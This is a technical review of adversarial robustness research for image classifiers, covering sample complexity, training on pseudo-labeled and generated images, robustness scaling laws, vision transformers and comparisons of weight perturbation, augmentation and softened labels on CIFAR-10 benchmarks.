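In their model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1. Class +1 has mean θ and class −1 has mean −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each number. A typical entry of θ has size 1, while σ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. For large $d$, a single number is therefore almost useless for predicting the class, and a classifier has to combine many of them.

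A simple way to learn is to average the $n$ labeled examples, $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and classify a new input $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. One example is enough for an error rate of at most 1%. Its noise makes every weight inaccurate, but the inaccuracies mostly cancel in the sum. An attacker can change each coordinate of $x$ by ε in the worst direction, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, as with any linear classifier, so the inaccuracies add up instead of canceling.

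Suppose there are a million inputs, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 16 and ε is 0.25. The table gives the score for the correct class.

| Examples averaged | Average score | Standard deviation | Drop under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 0.26 million | 3.2 million |
| 100 | 1.0 million | 0.03 million | 0.38 million |

A classifier trained on one example is almost never wrong on unaltered inputs, but the attack flips nearly all of its answers. Training on 100 examples enables it to withstand the same attack.

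The number of examples needed grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, unless ε is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is almost 50%, about the same as giving every input the same label. With so few examples, the best estimates of the two class means lie within ε of zero in every entry, so the attacker can shift both classes to the same place and make them indistinguishable.

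Other kinds of data don't have this problem. If every number in the input is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each number to the nearer of the two, and one example is again enough. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore shows that robustness can require a lot of data, but it doesn't establish how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

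### Photographs without labels

Labeling photographs is slow, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the additional examples don't need labels in the same Gaussian model. A classifier trained on a few labeled examples is accurate but not robust, and its predictions are good enough to label the rest.

Their method, robust self-training, applies this to images. They drew 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. To select them, they trained a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes plus an eleventh class for everything else, then took the 50,000 best matches for each of the ten, excluding any photograph too similar to a test image. They labeled these photographs using an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10; such labels are called pseudo-labels. They then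 trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and the pseudo-labeled photographs with the TRADES loss.

Robust accuracy under their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 images gave 0% robust accuracy, so more data helped only when combined with adversarial training.

On SVHN, pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels. With 73,000 labeled house numbers, robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding pseudo-labeled photographs still helped when half of them were irrelevant. Returns diminished, with 100,000 photographs giving about half the benefit of 500,000.

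### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced the additional photographs with synthetic ones:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate a large number of new images and label them with the classifier.
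3. Adversarially train a new network on batches that mix original and generated images.

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It is computed by passing real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classifier, and recording the internal features that it calculates for each image. If the features have means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for real and generated images, then

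$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the two sets have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 3, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same averages and spreads, though they may differ in other ways.

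Gowal and colleagues compared five generators by training a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each. Without generated images, the same network averaged 54.44% accuracy over ten training runs. The figures are for accuracy under AutoAttack combined with one further attack. The simplest generator fits a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and produces only colored blurs. DDPM, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

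| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even blurry synthetic images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, as long as most of each batch was real. FID predicts how the generators rank on robustness, except that StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but gives 2.6 points less robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorized the training photographs. FID does not detect memorization well, because copies of real images would get an excellent score.

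Larger networks and more images both helped.

| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | – | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

The networks in the last column also trained five times as long, so the improvement isn't due only to the number of images. The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images was more robust than the far larger WRN-70-16 trained without any. On ImageNet, whose training set is much larger, generated images added only 0.9 points.

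These results are hard to reconcile with the sample-complexity argument. The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so all the information in its images came from those photographs and the generator's design. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning method, including one that builds a generator first, so if 50,000 photographs had been too few for more than 57% robust accuracy, generated images could not have helped. The photographs contained useful information that adversarial training alone was not extracting, and the generator turned it into a form that the classifier could use.

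### Better images and longer training

Wang and colleagues changed little except the generator, replacing DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of about 1.8 on CIFAR-10 when generating images of a specified class. The specified class also serves as the label, so pseudo-labels aren't needed. With 50 million of these images, a WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had trained the same architecture on twice as many generated images, but its robust accuracy was 4.6 points lower and its clean accuracy 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 34.64%, the previous best without outside data, to 42.67%.

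Image quality also mattered when all the generated images came from EDM. Cutting the number of denoising steps from 20 to 5 raised the FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.4% to below 58%. This accuracy was still higher than without generated images.

Adding images helped only up to a point when training length was fixed. The table gives AutoAttack results for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, where an epoch is 50,000 images of any kind.

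| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million added about one percentage point of robust accuracy. But a run of 400 epochs draws at most about 16 million generated images, so the network was never trained on most of the largest set. With 20 million images, longer training raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 65.6% after 800 and 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training time to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy.

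In all, the same architecture improved from about 54% to 67%, but this took six times as much training and millions of generated images. No other approach has produced a gain this large. A better loss, weight perturbation, softer labels or augmentation typically adds one to four points under AutoAttack.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how much more data and computing power could improve robustness. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models use such formulas to decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data.

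The researchers varied three things:

- **Network size.** They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters.
- **Number of images.** The training sets contained 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million generated images, and networks saw almost every image only once.
- **Image quality.** Seven versions of three generators had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. EDM with 5, 6 or 10 denoising steps supplied up to 30 million images, and each of the other four versions up to 100 million.

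They measured the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a forty-step PGD attack and fitted

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. (The exponents α and β are unrelated to the earlier uses of these letters.) The fit gave $A$ = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two quantities depend on image quality:

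$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The table evaluates each term for a network with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65.

| Term | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $A/N^{\alpha}$ | The network is too small | 0.06 |
| $B'/D^{\beta}$ | There are too few images | 0.11 |
| $E'$ | Remains however large the network and dataset are | 0.56 |

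The total loss is 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert loss to accuracy, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 $L$, which gives about 71% here. Accuracy under their PGD attack is usually about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

Most of the loss is in the last term, which only better images can reduce. Worse images raise $E'$ and lower $B'$, so more of the loss remains at any scale and additional images remove less of it. In this example, doubling both the network and the dataset would take four times the computation, shrink each of the first two terms by about 15%, and raise accuracy by about two points.

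### What the computation buys

Training takes about $7{,}822 \cdot N \cdot D$ arithmetic operations. For 267 million parameters and 100 million images, that is

$$7{,}822 \times (2.67\times10^{8}) \times 10^{8} \approx 2\times10^{20} .$$

The usual rule for language models is only $6ND$. Part of the difference comes from the attack. An ordinary training step uses about as much compute as three forward passes, and a TRADES step with ten-step PGD uses about as much as 27, including 21 for the attack. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the architecture, because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

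The example has the same size and training length as the 70.69% network of Wang and colleagues. According to the scaling law, that network was too large for the compute used, and a smaller one trained on more images would have done better. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a WRN-82-8, for which the scaling law gives about 340 million training images at the same compute. They then used about seven times as much compute to train a WRN-94-16.

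| Network | Parameters | Operations | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 beat a network more than three times its size, but its training images were also somewhat better and more varied. By the fitted formula, the change in size and data alone accounts for well under a point. The practical advantage is clearer, since a smaller network needs less computation to classify each image.

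The WRN-94-16, which led RobustBench in the copy saved on 2 April 2026, processed 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original photographs. That is five times as many samples as the largest run in the grid, so this network tests the formula outside the range of the fit. The formula gives about 74%, close to the measured result.

### The predicted ceiling

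With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality (FID = 0), only the term $E$ = 0.48 remains, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images at the study's best FID, 1.65, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues also had people classify attacked images and found a limit near 90%, because some of the images no longer showed the labeled class.

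They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extrapolates by a factor of four billion from the largest run in the grid by compute, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula would require a network with trillions of parameters and a training set of tens of trillions of perfect images, whereas the fit covers at most 316 million parameters and 100 million imperfect images.

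The ceiling is also uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that allows for networks overfitting sooner on poor images. It puts the permanent loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Both ceiling estimates assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far above the accuracies used to fit it. The short-range prediction that more computation brings small and shrinking gains has much better support than the exact ceiling.

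### Architecture

The scaling law is based only on WideResNets, and its constants could differ for other architectures. Modifying the WideResNet has helped little so far. On RobustBench, in the copy saved on 2 April 2026, a redesigned version, RaWideResNet-70-16, scores 71.07%, only 0.4 points more than the standard WRN-70-16 with the same number of synthetic images.

Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the patches at once, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighboring pixels. They tend to need a lot of data, and researchers had long considered them unsuitable for robust classification on small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained them on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated.

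| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

After equal training, the smaller transformer's robust accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the WRN-70-16's, with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. The transformers used a different optimizer, Lion, but this doesn't seem to explain their lead, because switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion raised its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

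The transformer's longest run scored 1.3 points higher than the WideResNet's 73.71%. Both networks processed about 500 million samples, but the transformer had fewer parameters and used a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, with a slightly worse FID. The scaling law predicts only about 73% for a WideResNet with these settings, even under the easier PGD attack. The law therefore describes one family of networks, not a limit on adversarial training in general. The April 2026 copy of RobustBench does not list the transformer, so its score comes from the researchers' own AutoAttack run.

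Generated data was essential to this result. In a shorter experiment with forty-step PGD, a ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on the original photographs and 73.8% when trained with nine generated images for every original.

### Data quality and the generator's own features

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. The attackers had no access to the models' weights. Attack success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters, but larger models also tended to have more data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Some models trained on carefully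 selected images did better than others trained on far larger collections, which is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results that image quality matters as well as quantity. The attacks had no ℓ∞ limit, so these success rates are a poor guide to AutoAttack scores.

Generated images may also not be the best way to pass on what a generator has learned. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. During adversarial training, the method feeds a slightly noisy copy of each original image to the frozen diffusion model and records the resulting features. An added loss trains the classifier to produce similar features from the attacked image, with a small trainable network translating between the two. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so classifying an image takes no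 more computation than before.

A simple classifier built on the diffusion features resisted very small attacks better than an ordinary network, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Adding the features to adversarial training raised clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 experiments used up to 50 million synthetic images from the diffusion model that supplied the features, so training on even that many images had not captured everything useful that the model had learned from the original 50,000 photographs.

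## Which works best under equal conditions: weight perturbation, self-adaptive training or augmentation?

RobustBench lists networks trained with each of these methods on the same architecture, WRN-34-10, without additional real or synthetic images. The scores below come from the copy saved on 2 April 2026. OA-AT, a 2022 method designed to withstand changes larger than 8/255, ranks highest among all entries under these restrictions.

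| Entry | Year | Clean | AutoAttack | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 0.031 |
| Self-adaptive training with TRADES | 2020 | 83.48% | 53.34% | 0.031 |
| AWP with TRADES | 2020 | 85.36% | 56.17% | 8/255 |
| DAJAT (augmentation) | 2022 | 88.71% | 57.81% | 8/255 |
| OA-AT | 2022 | 85.32% | 58.04% | 8/255 |

The networks behind these scores differ in ε, training length and weight averaging, as well as in method. DAJAT also combines augmentation with AWP, so its score can't show whether augmentation beats weight perturbation. Without accounting for these differences, the scores suggest that self-adaptive training does almost nothing, AWP helps a lot and augmentation helps most.

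The difference in ε matters least. The TRADES and self-adaptive training networks faced changes of at most 0.031, or 7.9/255, rather than 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues tested a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES and AWP at two limits, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.87% at 8/255 to 23.27% at 16/255. That is about 4 points for each additional 1/255, so the smaller limit adds roughly 0.4 points to the robust accuracy of TRADES and self-adaptive training.

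Training settings matter more. The self-adaptive network was trained for 100 epochs, and the AWP and DAJAT networks for 200. When Addepalli and colleagues retrained OA-AT on a WRN-34-10 for 110 epochs, it scored 55.93%, 2.1 points below the leaderboard entry for the same method. They held out 1,000 training images for validation in that run, but losing so few images is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

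DAJAT also uses weight averaging, unlike the three entries above it. The averaging probably explains little of its lead over AWP, because adding it to TRADES with AWP raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on a WRN-34-10 and lowered it by 0.2 points on a ResNet-18.

Papers report different accuracies even for baselines that should be identical. For a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD on CIFAR-10, Wu, Wang and Chen report 48.81% under AutoAttack, Addepalli and colleagues report 48.75%, Liu reports 47.88%, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 44.28%. This 4.5-point range is larger than the gain from most of the methods compared here. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of it, since Wu, Wang and Chen's network fell to 43.19% by the end of training. A gain is therefore most informative when the same researchers trained the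 baseline with the same settings.

### AWP against older remedies and CutMix

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang compared AWP with four older remedies for overfitting on a PreAct ResNet-18: cutout, mixup, and L1 and L2 penalties on the weights. They measured robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at every checkpoint. Only AWP beat early stopping, raising peak robust accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%.

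The comparison somewhat favored AWP. Wu, Xia and Wang tried a range of sizes for AWP's weight shift but took the settings for the other remedies from Rice and colleagues. Judging by later results, those settings were poor for augmentation. The mixup setting made the dominant image 72% of each blend on average, compared with 90% under the best setting Rebuffi and colleagues found. The cutout patch was 14 pixels wide, while 20 worked best for Rebuffi and colleagues.

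The experiment also does not refute the later success with CutMix. Wu, Xia and Wang did not test CutMix, and they did not average the weights, which Rebuffi and colleagues had to do for CutMix to beat ordinary cropping. Even with averaging, CutMix's advantage was only 1.8 points on a ResNet-18, which is closer to the network in the AWP experiment.

Addepalli and colleagues compare CutMix directly with AWP, using a result the CutMix team supplied at their request for a WRN-34-10 trained for only 110 epochs. This table reports robust accuracy under forty-step PGD.

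| WRN-34-10, 110 epochs | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.72% | 56.92% |
| CutMix | 87.24% | 57.60% |
| AWP with TRADES | 85.35% | 59.13% |
| DAJAT | 88.90% | 60.97% |

AWP's robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher than CutMix's in this comparison, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. After 400 epochs, however, CutMix reached 58.09% accuracy under attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack, while the AWP entry on the leaderboard, trained for 200 epochs, has 56.17%. CutMix therefore seems to need longer training to overtake AWP, although a fair test would also train AWP for 400 epochs.

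The two networks may also differ in their activation function, which transforms the signals between layers. Rebuffi and colleagues use Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with CutMix, its robust accuracy under GAMA, an attack about as strong as AutoAttack, was 49.2% with Swish and 46.6% with ReLU. Applying weight decay to the batch normalization layers as well as the other weights reduced it to 36.4%, so a researcher who tried CutMix with the wrong defaults could reasonably conclude that it didn't help.

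### Gains over each paper's own baseline

The next table gives gains in AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint. Each gain is measured against a baseline from the same paper, except for AWP with TRADES, which is compared with a published baseline. "Averaging" means both the method and its baseline used weight averaging.

| Method | Network | Training | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | WRN-34-10 | Plain PGD | 1.4 |
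| AWP | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 3.1 |
| CutMix | WRN-34-10 | TRADES, averaging | 3.0 |
| AROID (augmentation) | WRN-34-10 | Plain PGD | 3.7 |
| Annealed self-distillation | WRN-34-10 | Plain PGD, averaging | 0.1 |
| Annealed self-distillation | ResNet-18 | Plain PGD, averaging | 0.9 |
| Self-adaptive training | ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 2.5 |
| IDBH (augmentation) | PreAct ResNet-18 | Plain PGD | 2.5 |

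Augmentation has the best results on the large network, and AWP is close behind when the loss is TRADES. Augmentation also raises clean accuracy there, by 3.2 points with AROID and 1.3 with CutMix, while AWP changes it by less than a point either way.

Softened labels do about as well as augmentation on the small network, but the evidence for the large one is limited. The 0.1-point result is for annealed self-distillation, and the WRN-34-10 results for self-adaptive training itself all use TRADES.

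Softened labels may be more useful on datasets with more classes. Wu, Wang and Chen added annealed self-distillation to TRADES on a ResNet-18, and AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They did not use averaged weights in these experiments. When there are many classes, an image probably resembles several of them, so a label that reflects those resemblances carries more information.

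In one table, Liu lists a ResNet-18 at 50.21% under AutoAttack with self-adaptive training and 50.66% with IDBH, an augmentation method. However, the learning rate dropped in steps for the first network, and rose and then fell smoothly for the second. In Liu's own experiments with plain PGD training, switching from the stepped to the smooth schedule raised accuracy at the last checkpoint from 41.07% to 45.19%. The different schedules could therefore explain IDBH's 0.45-point lead, so it doesn't show which method is better.

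It also matters whether researchers compare losses or accuracies. Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing and label noise greatly reduced the rise in adversarial test loss during overfitting but did not reduce errors as much. A network with softer predictions has a lower loss on the images it gets wrong, even if it makes the same number of errors. Softened labels can therefore look better in plots of loss than in accuracy under AutoAttack.

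### Do the gains add up?

If the methods fix different problems, their gains should add up when they are combined. But if they all prevent the same overfitting, a second method should add less than it does alone.

Even the gains from two kinds of augmentation overlap. Using a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging, Rebuffi and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 54.44% with cropping, 57.50% with CutMix and 56.51% with a version of RandAugment without its harmful transformations. If the gains over cropping, 3.06 and 2.07 points, were fully additive, combining CutMix and RandAugment would give 59.57%. The combination reached 58.09%, only 0.59 points more than CutMix alone.

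The gains from augmentation and AWP overlap less. When Li and colleagues applied AWP with the same settings to both AROID and crop-and-flip augmentation, about 70% of AROID's lead remained. AWP also raised IDBH's peak on a WRN-34-10 by at least as much as it does for plain PGD training with ordinary cropping.

Addepalli and colleagues added DAJAT to three other methods, training each for 110 epochs on a WRN-34-10. One of the three, helper-based adversarial training, aims to recover some of the clean accuracy that a network loses through adversarial training. The researchers also attacked the networks with changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit.

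| Base method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | With DAJAT | AutoAttack, 16/255 | With DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP with TRADES | 55.87% | 56.96% | 23.27% | 19.73% |
| OA-AT | 55.93% | 57.64% | 24.05% | 24.56% |
| Helper-based training | 51.46% | 53.85% | 16.76% | 16.50% |

At 8/255, DAJAT added 1.1 to 2.4 points, with the largest gain for the weakest base method. Combining it with AWP made the network more robust at 8/255 but 3.5 points less robust at 16/255. The combination therefore both added robustness and shifted some of it from larger changes to smaller ones, and the usual benchmark can't detect that shift.

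At 200 epochs, DAJAT led AWP by 1.6 points. The researchers describe the AWP network as using weight averaging, but its clean and robust accuracy match the leaderboard's AWP entry to two decimal places, so it is probably the published network, which had no averaging. Averaging barely affects AWP, so adding it would change the gap little.

Softened labels add least to the other methods on a large network, where annealed self-distillation gained only about 0.25 points on top of AWP and weight averaging. Combining softer outputs with augmentation helps more on a ResNet-18. Liu replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled squared-error loss, which also discourages high confidence in the correct class. With IDBH augmentation, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 51.54%, and adding weight averaging raised it to 52.30%.

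Some combinations of these methods lower accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues quote results for self-ensemble adversarial training, which averages weights during training, with and without CutMix. Adding CutMix raised robust accuracy from 55.67% to 56.03% on a WRN-34-10 but lowered it from 51.3% to 49.1% on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell on both networks. The ResNet-18 result conflicts with the 1.8-point gain that Rebuffi and colleagues found on a ResNet-18 with weight averaging, which is another sign that the effect of CutMix depends heavily on the rest of the training setup.

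Combining more techniques has brought small gains since 2022. *DAT* (2024) creates new training images by mixing the strengths of their spatial frequencies, and also uses AWP and weight averaging. It beat IDBH under AutoAttack by 0.48 points on a WRN-34-10 and 0.45 on a ResNet-18. Under twenty-step PGD the leads were 1.18 and 1.36 points, so most of the advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

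A rough calculation also suggests that augmentation and AWP are worth using together, but that each helps less when the other is already in use. If AWP's gain of 3.1 points and CutMix's 3.0 were both added to the original TRADES score, a WRN-34-10 would reach 59.2%. Augmentation combined with AWP and averaging actually scores around 58%, for example 58.16% with IDBH.

### Whether the gains survive more data

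All three methods reduce overfitting to 50,000 photographs, so they should matter less when the training set is larger. Wu, Xia and Wang added AWP to networks that had used outside data in two different ways, and the results fit this expectation in one experiment and contradicted it in the other.

| Training | Network | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
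|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no outside data | WRN-34-10 | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| Pre-training on other images | WRN-28-10 | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

With the pseudo-labeled photographs, AWP added only 0.52 points of robust accuracy, compared with 3.09 when applied to TRADES. Out of 10,000 test images, the model with AWP classified 52 more correctly under attack but 144 fewer without an attack, which is a poor tradeoff for most purposes. The change in architecture probably doesn't explain the smaller gain, because AWP added 2.47 points to the pre-trained network, which was also a WRN-28-10.

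A more likely explanation is how the network used the outside data. A pre-trained network learns from other images first, then finishes its training on CIFAR-10 alone, where it can still overfit. In the last experiment, the additional photographs were in the training set throughout. Wu, Xia and Wang had also found that training on them flattened the loss landscape even without AWP, so there was less left for AWP to flatten.

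Augmentation follows a similar pattern. With 500,000 additional photographs, the effect of CutMix depended on the size of the network. With a million synthetic images, the advantage over crop and flip disappeared. Wang and colleagues, who ran the second test, suggest that the value of augmentation may depend on implementation details.

Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared DAJAT with TRADES and AWP using two-step attacks. DAJAT gained 5 to 9 points of clean accuracy, and the gains were largest with little data. Its robust accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on average. When data is scarce, augmentation seems to help much more on ordinary images than on attacked ones.

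The evidence on softened labels is weaker. Wu, Wang and Chen report that a WRN-34-10 with annealed self-distillation outperformed other methods with or without additional data. Because those methods also differ in other ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

Weight averaging helps even when data is plentiful. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it raised robust accuracy with 500,000 additional photographs, when there was no robust overfitting left to prevent.

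Differences between recipes are also hard to measure at this scale. With a million generated images, Liu reports 61.95% for a WRN-28-10 trained with the squared-error loss and IDBH, compared with 61.46% for the recipe of Wang and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues measured 63.35% with the same architecture, number of images and training length. The two results for their recipe differ by 1.89 points, almost four times the 0.49-point improvement Liu claims.

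### Time and memory

Self-adaptive training adds the least overhead of the three, with almost no extra training time and about 2 megabytes of stored targets on CIFAR-10. AWP adds about 8% to the training time. CutMix takes almost no time per image, but its best results came after 400 epochs, twice as many as AWP used. A 400-epoch run with a WRN-28-10 took Rebuffi and colleagues an average of 2.5 hours on 32 specialized processor cores.

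DAJAT trains on three versions of every image, which would normally lengthen training. Addepalli and colleagues offset this by using two attack steps on each version, six in all, instead of ten steps on one. They timed the methods for a WRN-34-10 on one RTX 3090 graphics card. The second row uses their two-step method without the complex augmentation.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 110 epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
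|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP, ten steps | 1,633 | 50 | 85.10% | 55.87% |
| TRADES with AWP, two steps, growing ε | 472 | 14 | 86.71% | 55.36% |
| DAJAT, two steps per version | 1,381 | 42 | 88.90% | 56.96% |

The whole saving in training time comes from changing the attack. Using two steps with a growing ε reduced training time by 71% and lowered robust accuracy by half a point. DAJAT then used most of the saved time to train on augmented images and gained 1.6 points. The growing ε is essential on a large network. With ε fixed at 8/255, DAJAT's robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 57.2% to 47.3%, even with weight averaging.

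Memory is less of an obstacle. The WRN-34-10 has 46.2 million parameters, which take 185 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. AWP stores its weight shift until it removes it, and weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, so each needs about another 185 megabytes. DAJAT's second set of batch normalization layers adds only 23,000 parameters, or less than a tenth of a megabyte. However, the intermediate results of a forward pass usually take far more memory than the weights, and processing three versions of each image in one batch roughly triples them.

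For someone with only CIFAR-10 and one graphics card, DAJAT is a better choice than ten-step AWP. It is faster and has higher clean and robust accuracy, at least at the usual ε.

### How much comes from method and how much from scale

Two pairs of leaderboard entries suggest how much researchers have gained from better methods and from more data. Among WRN-34-10 networks trained without additional images, robust accuracy rose 4.96 points, from 53.08% for TRADES in 2019 to 58.04% for OA-AT in 2022. No later entry in this group had passed OA-AT in the copy of RobustBench saved on 2 April 2026. Among WRN-28-10 networks trained with synthetic images, robust accuracy rose 6.58 points, from 60.73% in 2021 to 67.31% in 2023.

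Only part of the first increase is due to new methods. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with the TRADES loss, ordinary cropping and weight averaging, and it reached 55.13%. About two of the five points could therefore be gained through longer training, Swish, a higher weight decay and averaging. AWP, softened labels and new augmentations can together account for only the remaining three.

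The leaderboard also understates how well these methods can perform because it omits the CutMix and IDBH networks, which reached 58.09% and 58.16% on the same architecture. Their lead over OA-AT is too small to mean much.

For the second increase, the results of Wang and colleagues provide intermediate steps.

| WRN-28-10 | Robust accuracy | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million DDPM images (2021) | 60.73% | – |
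| 1 million EDM images, 400 epochs | 63.35% | 2.6 |
| 20 million EDM images, 400 epochs | 63.8% | 0.5 |
| 20 million EDM images, 2,400 epochs | 67.3% | 3.5 |
| Decoupled KL loss, 20 million images (2024) | 67.73% | 0.4 |

More than half of the increase to 67.3% came from training six times as long, and most of the rest came when a better generator replaced the old one. Other training settings changed along with the generator, so that step doesn't isolate the generator's effect. The gain credited to each change also depends on the order in which the changes were made. Longer training helps only if there are enough images to prevent overfitting, so some of the 3.5 points gained from it are due to the 20 million images.

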